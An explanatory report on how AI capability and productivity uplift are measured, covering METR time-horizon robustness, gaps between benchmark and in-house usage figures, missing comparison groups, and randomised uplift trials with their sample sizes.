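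*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how errors in METR's human completion times would affect its results. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could become 12 or 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The measure is therefore better for tracking progress than for helping an employer judge which jobs a model can finish. The horizons also require a model to complete a task only half the time, which is a low standard for most jobs.

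### Observing systems in use

Watching a system at work avoids some of these problems because the tasks are real, with missing information and changing instructions. It can also reveal failures no one would have thought to test for. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons Naam estimated from benchmarks with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

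These ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and because the companies may define success or measure human time differently from METR. But even if the true ratios were a tenth as large, an employer who planned around the benchmark would expect far more from the models than they could do.

Observing a system in real work can mislead too, because companies and users publicise successes and often forget failures. Some mathematical results, for example, are announced without the number of attempts. People also help the system by choosing suitable tasks, correcting its mistakes and stepping in when it gets stuck, so a record of good results may reflect their skill as much as the system's.

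The most serious problem is usually the lack of a comparison group. A law firm might give its simplest contracts to an AI system and find serious errors in 4% of them, while its lawyers make serious errors in 6% of the rest. If the lawyers would have made serious errors in only 1% of the simple contracts, the system's error rate is four times what theirs would have been, although it looks lower in the firm's figures.

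METR faced this problem in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup. METR had far more access than an ordinary outsider, but it could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that did not use AI. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

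People's impressions of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for comparing their work with and without it. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now far out of date, but people may be just as bad at judging how much newer ones help them.

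Random assignment can provide the missing comparison. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the models were assigned at random, the better programmers could not all choose the newer one. The study was a pilot with a single task, and it measured people and models working together, not what either model could do alone.

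An employer can run a similar trial on its own work, but it may need hundreds of tasks to get a clear result. Suppose a firm randomly assigns 100 tasks to a system and 100 to its staff, and reviewers who don't know the source accept 70% of the system's work and 80% of the staff's. The 95% interval for the difference is about 12 points either way, so the system could be anywhere from 22 points worse than the staff to 2 points better. With 400 tasks in each group and the same acceptance rates, the margin would halve to about 6 points, which is enough to show that the staff were better.
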